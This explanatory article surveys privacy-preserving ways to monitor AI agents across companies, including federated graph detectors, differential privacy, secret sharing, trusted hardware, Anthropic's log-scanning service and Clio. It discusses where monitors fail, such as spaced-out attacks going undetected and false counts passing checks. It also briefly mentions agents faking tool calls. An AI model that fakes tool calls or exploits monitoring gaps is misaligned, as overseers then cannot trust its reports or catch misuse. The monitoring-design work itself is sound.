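To train on fragments, the companies would first have to match their records from the same run, for instance through a shared run number. The hotel agent would appear in both graphs, with its full history in one and a few messages in the other. *Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that two clients' vectors for the same node may not be comparable. Using the same fixed text-embedding model, as FGLGuard's clients do, would make the detector's inputs comparable.

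The companies would then have to deal with the missing neighbours. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Subgraph Federated Learning with Missing Neighbor Generation*, proposed a method called FedSage+ that fills them in with artificial ones:

1. Each client hides some of its own nodes and their links.
2. It trains a generator to predict how many neighbours each remaining node has lost and what they were like.
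3. It sends the generator and its inputs to the other clients, which compare the predictions with their own nodes and return corrections.
4. Each client adds generated neighbours to its fragment, and all clients train the shared model on the completed fragments.

The third step requires each client to share internal representations of its nodes, which for agents would come from private messages. *Deep Efficient Private Neighbor Generation for Subgraph Federated Learning* (2024) describes each client sending these representations to all the others, so the number of transfers also grows quickly as clients join.

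FedSage+ did well on four real graphs that the experimenters had divided artificially, but its approach is poorly suited to catching attacks. A generator trained on ordinary runs would fill in a normal-looking pricing agent for the travel company even if the real one had been compromised. Generated neighbours also cannot raise the limit on recall, β ≤ α + d, because they add no evidence about the run being checked.

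New evidence would have to come from the hotel chain during the run. Most simply, the chain could honestly report a risk score for its agent, which the travel company could use in FGLGuard's upstream check.

Someone would also have to label the training episodes. FGLGuard's judge reads the complete record, which neither company has. The travel company might see only that the price kept changing, and the hotel chain might see a faulty price table without knowing that the table had spoiled a deal.

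Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a monitor on such divided runs. Yang, Kou and colleagues searched the literature up to 29 September 2026 and found no federated evaluator of agent trajectories, although FGLGuard arguably is one for whole episodes. The closest work is FedWave, presented in *Weaving in the Clouds*, which handles workflows whose stages belong to different organisations, but it trains the agents to work better together and does not monitor them. Research on other kinds of graph has moved on to finer problems, such as fragments that overlap unevenly. *FairGFL* (2025) addresses that problem and notes that privacy restrictions make it hard to access the data clients have in common. Companies whose agents all deal with the same large booking platform would face the same difficulty.

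## Other ways to monitor without pooling private records

Leaving raw records with the company that holds them, as FGLGuard does, is only part of what companies may want. Suppose the travel company, the hotel chain and an airline want to know how often attackers targeted their agents last month, and hire an auditor to monitor this and publish a total. They may have three different aims:

- to keep records from the monitor, so that the auditor never reads a customer's request;
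- to keep records from one another, so that the hotel chain does not learn how many incidents the travel company had;
- to keep individuals out of the published results, so that no reader can work out whether a particular traveller's booking was among those attacked.

A technique that achieves one of these may do nothing for the others. Federated averaging, for example, does nothing by itself for the third.

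### Noise in published counts

Differential privacy keeps individuals out of published results by limiting how much one record can affect them. Let D and D′ be two sets of episodes that differ in a single episode, and let A be the randomised procedure that turns a set into a result. A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ R)

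A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with a given episode as without it.

To publish a count of flagged episodes, the auditor can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If one episode changes the count by at most one, noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough, or about 1.4 for ε = 1. If the true count is 1,000, the published figure will be between 997 and 1,003 about 95% of the time. If the true count is 1, the published figure might be −0.6 or 2.3, but a true count of 0 could easily produce either figure too.

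The noise hides a single incident from a monitor as well as from a curious reader. Suppose someone who sees only the published count wants an alarm whenever there has been an incident. Let R be the results that set off the alarm, and let D contain one incident and D′ none. The two probabilities in the definition are then the alarm's recall β and its false-alarm rate α, so

β ≤ e^ε · α

With ε = 1 and a 1% limit on false alarms, recall is at most 2.7%. Such counts will therefore rarely catch a first attack, but they can reliably show that attacks have risen from 1,000 to 1,100 a month.

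This guarantee applies to one episode at a time. If one traveller took 20 trips and the monitor flagged them all, removing that traveller changes the count by 20. The same noise then allows a ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no meaningful protection. The auditor could protect all of that traveller's trips together by adding 20 times as much noise, and a count of 1,000 would still usually be accurate to within 60. The values of ε also add up across statistics, so ten statistics about the same episodes, each with ε = 1, together guarantee only ε = 10.

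In this arrangement the auditor still sees the true count and can read the records behind it. Each company could instead add its own noise before reporting, which would raise the standard deviation of the three-company total from 1.4 to 2.4. The auditor would then have no individual episodes to investigate.

### Adding up secret shares

With secure multi-party computation, several parties can calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. In the simplest case, three companies add up their counts. Each company splits its count into three numbers between 0 and 999, called shares. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count, ignoring the thousands. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

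| Company | Its count | Share held by the travel company | Share held by the hotel chain | Share held by the airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | 12 | 415 | 802 | 795 |
| Hotel chain | 7 | 268 | 90 | 649 |
| Airline | 30 | 931 | 377 | 722 |
| Sum, ignoring the thousands | 49 | 614 | 269 | 166 |

Each company adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 1,049, so the total, modulo 1,000, is 49. The hotel chain received 802 and 377, but any other pair of numbers was equally likely, whatever the true counts were.

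This hides each company's count from the other companies, and from the auditor if the auditor receives only the announced sums. The auditor then learns that there were 49 incidents but cannot tell which company had most of them or inspect any individual episode.

The total can still reveal something about the individual counts. The hotel chain can subtract its own 7 and learn that the other two had 42 between them. If the hotel chain and the airline tell each other their counts, they can work out the travel company's 12. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) warns of this kind of subtraction by colluding participants. Adding noise to the counts before sharing them would make these inferences less precise, so the two techniques work well together. Neither protects against a false count, such as the travel company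 entering 0 instead of 12.

Computing the sum takes very little communication, since each company sends two shares and announces one number. More complicated checks, such as those that multiply secret values or compare them with a threshold, take more messages. Still, one comparison might be enough for a run that spans two companies. The travel company and the hotel chain could find out whether the higher of their agents' two risk scores exceeds a threshold, without revealing either score.

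### Agreed checks on trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. Companies could use one to run a monitor on their combined records:

1. They agree on a program, such as a detector that outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", and compute its digital fingerprint.
2. The hardware loads the program and signs a statement of the fingerprint of the code it is running. This is called attestation.
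3. Each company checks the signature and the fingerprint, then sends its records in encrypted form.
4. The program decrypts the records inside the protected area, runs the check and releases only the agreed output.

If the hardware works as intended, this hides each company's records from the auditor and the other companies. Unlike a sum of counts, the check can use the full text from both sides of a negotiation, so it could examine a run split between companies as a single graph. But the auditor learns only the output, so to find out which message was suspicious, it would need a new program that every company accepts.

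Attestation also has limits. Kotevska and colleagues point out that it provides evidence of which code ran but does not show that the code enforced the right disclosure policy. An agreed program with a fault that let customers' names into its output would still pass attestation. Other users of the same machine may learn something from the program's timing or its use of shared memory. The hardware also cannot detect whether the hotel chain has left out the logs of its compromised pricing agent.

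### Scans inside the customer's storage

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a commercial service that also runs the check where the records are kept. In June 2026 the company announced that it would keep all customers' prompts and responses for its most capable models for 30 days. Many regulated firms had expected it to store nothing. The company's reason, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), is that sophisticated misuse spreads across many tasks, sessions and accounts. For example, someone with a stolen password may send requests that look ordinary individually. This fits the earlier calculation, in which weak signals from separate runs added up provided the monitor could link the runs.

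Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company planned to release an early version in November 2026. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds a possible problem, the customer receives an alert with details of the transcripts involved. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the data.

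The arrangement lets the monitor's software read the records but keeps them from its staff. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, its employees do not need to review the records. The customer's staff investigate alerts instead, and they may already have clearance to read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Anthropic expects its fees to be "immaterial" next to the cost of the cloud storage, so the larger expense for many customers will probably be the staff who answer the alerts.

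Anthropic gives up some ability to investigate. If one attacker used stolen accounts at ten companies, Anthropic might receive ten alerts, but it could not compare the transcripts to see whether the same person was behind them. If a customer's own managers are misusing the model, the detailed alert goes to them. Anthropic also does not say how long a period the software analyses at once, so outsiders cannot judge how far apart an attacker would have to space the steps to avoid detection. Metz's report gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

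OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own, according to The Stack. OpenAI is also running early tests of "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its systems process them. Any check for misuse would then presumably have to run inside the protected system or on the customer's side.

### Clio and Anthropic Insights

A developer that already holds the records can reduce how many of them its staff read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in millions of conversations:

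1. A language model extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. The software calculates others directly, such as the number of turns.
2. The software turns one facet into a vector for each conversation and groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories down to specific ones.
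5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map and can colour them by other facets, such as language.

Four measures protect privacy. The model is instructed to omit private information when it extracts facets and again when it summarises clusters. The software discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

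In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because the experimenters generated the synthetic ones from the categories. A privacy check on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

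To test how well Clio finds misuse, which the 94% does not measure, Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude to score how concerning each conversation was and compared the scores with flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Averaged by cluster, the scores and flags had a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers were wrongly flagging advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and were missing translations of sexually explicit text. However, the comparison treats Claude's scores as correct, so it could not reveal misuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

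Clio has also found groups of related accounts. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were part of a coordinated operation and removed them.

The privacy protection is much weaker in safety work of this kind. Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Privacy then depends mainly on rules about who may see the results. That seems unavoidable, since banning an account requires identifying it.

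Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a million episodes include 100 bad ones, ten each of ten different kinds. If the software discards clusters of fewer than 50 episodes, none of the ten kinds can appear as its own cluster. The bad episodes will be discarded or mixed in with thousands of harmless ones in larger clusters.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies with it. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* names them as METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and reports that each study covered about 250,000 conversations. METR's came from Claude Code, a coding agent. The researchers never received raw transcripts, so aggregate analysis kept the records from outside monitors in this case. Anthropic reviewed their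 write-ups for accuracy and asked for corrections to how they described the tool, but the researchers drew their own conclusions.

Outside researchers who get only summaries can study what people use agents for, but they cannot check what happened in a particular run. A summary of the agents' tasks might have left out the faked tool calls that METR found in the Hugging Face investigation.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit of the pilot, and the outside testers could not identify any user. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, had found that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats in a local copy of Clio. They argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that checks by language models will not be enough without a formal guarantee. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be, but acknowledged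 the general risk and is exploring further protections. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what an attacker can do. But a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a better attack may exist.

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but found it difficult to apply to detailed written summaries. *Urania* (2025) shows that it can be done, with some loss of quality in the summaries. Its guarantee covers only single conversations, and protecting everything one user has written remains an open problem.

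### Protecting the data that agents handle

Several proposals for "federated" or "privacy-preserving" agents protect the data that agents share but do not monitor how the agents behave. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called Federated Silos Coordination. Each agent has access to one domain of a user's life, such as health or money, and may not communicate with the others. A coordinator sends requests only to the agents it needs and receives only the minimum each task requires. Before sharing a value, an agent makes it less precise, for example by replacing an income with a range. A patient who wants an affordable treatment for high blood pressure would get advice based on both domains, but the medical agent would never see the patient's debts.

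The developers illustrate this design with scenarios but have not tested it. It hides records from other participants and from any monitor that sees only what the coordinator receives. That monitor could check which agents the coordinator consulted, but not whether the medical agent had read the patient's history correctly. The design also assumes that someone knows in advance how much detail a task needs. In the trip example, a silo that shared only "arrives in the morning" would have followed its privacy rules but left out the date, as the researcher's note did.

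Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested a design called EPEAgents in *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*. A filtering agent on a trusted server reads the user's full profile and passes each of the other agents only the parts relevant to its role. The researchers used 25 invented profiles and asked agents questions that some of them had no authority to answer. On multiple-choice questions about finance, the share of correct refusals rose from 16% to 98% with GPT-o1 but only from 12% to 56% with Gemini-1.5, so the protection depends heavily on the model. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most about two percentage points.

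Those scores measure whether agents refuse a direct question, which is easier than never leaking a detail in a message. The server also still has access to everything, so an operator could run a monitor there with a complete view of the profile and the messages, but anyone who broke into the server would have the same view.

GUARDIAN-FC, a design from Veeraragavan and Nygård (2025), in *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?*, does involve monitoring, but of the privacy techniques themselves. Each organisation's computer sends a signed status report about once a second. It contains technical measurements, such as how much of the ε budget the calculation has used, and no raw data. A control program compares the reports with fixed rules and sends back signed commands:

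- If the calculation exceeds its ε budget, it stops the job.
- If a participant's secret shares repeatedly fail a validity check, it isolates that participant.
- If a calculation on encrypted data is close to accumulating too much numerical error, it orders a reset.

The program records every command in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Veeraragavan and Nygård describe how the system should respond in three scenarios but report no experiments. In the three-company count, GUARDIAN-FC could detect a badly formed share, but not a travel company that entered 0 instead of 12, because the shares of a false number are as valid as those of a true one. It also would not show whether any company's agents were under attack.

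### Claims that hold across institutions

A combination of these techniques can leak private information even when each one works as promised. Suppose the three companies publish their total of 49 incidents, then publish a corrected total of 42 for the same month because the hotel chain has withdrawn. Each total hides the individual counts, but anyone can subtract one from the other and learn that the hotel chain had seven incidents.

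Kotevska and colleagues want institutions to state each privacy claim in a form that makes such gaps visible. A claim has six parts, and for the hotel chain's count they might be:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| What it protects | The hotel chain's number of incidents |
| From whom | The other two companies |
| Through which channel | Secret shares and published totals |
| What they may learn | The total for all three companies |
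| Guarantee | No company learns more than the total if all follow the rules and none collude |
| Evidence | A mathematical proof and a record of the software version in use |

The corrected total breaks the fourth line, even though the secret sharing worked perfectly. To find such failures, a reviewer has to consider everything one observer can see across all the claims. Showing that the observer's view through each channel is safe does not show that the views are safe in combination.

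Some of those channels, such as timing, are easy to forget. Kotevska and colleagues cite measurements from a supercomputer on which up to 96 clients trained a model together. Communication took about 33 seconds per round with few clients and 275 seconds with many, so someone who could only time the rounds might learn something about who was taking part. Nobody has shown that the timing identifies a particular institution. But if a company joins a monitoring scheme only after an attack, the fact that it joined may be sensitive, and differential privacy for single episodes would not hide it. Kotevska and colleagues extend the definition so that it can cover an institution's participation, but no system in their example meets the extended version.

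The proposal is a method for writing and checking claims about what information leaks out. It has been worked through for an imaginary research consortium but not yet tried on a real one. It does not address whether the data going in are true. Companies that monitor their agents together would need separate claims about that, such as who checks that a reported count matches the logs and what the checker has to see.
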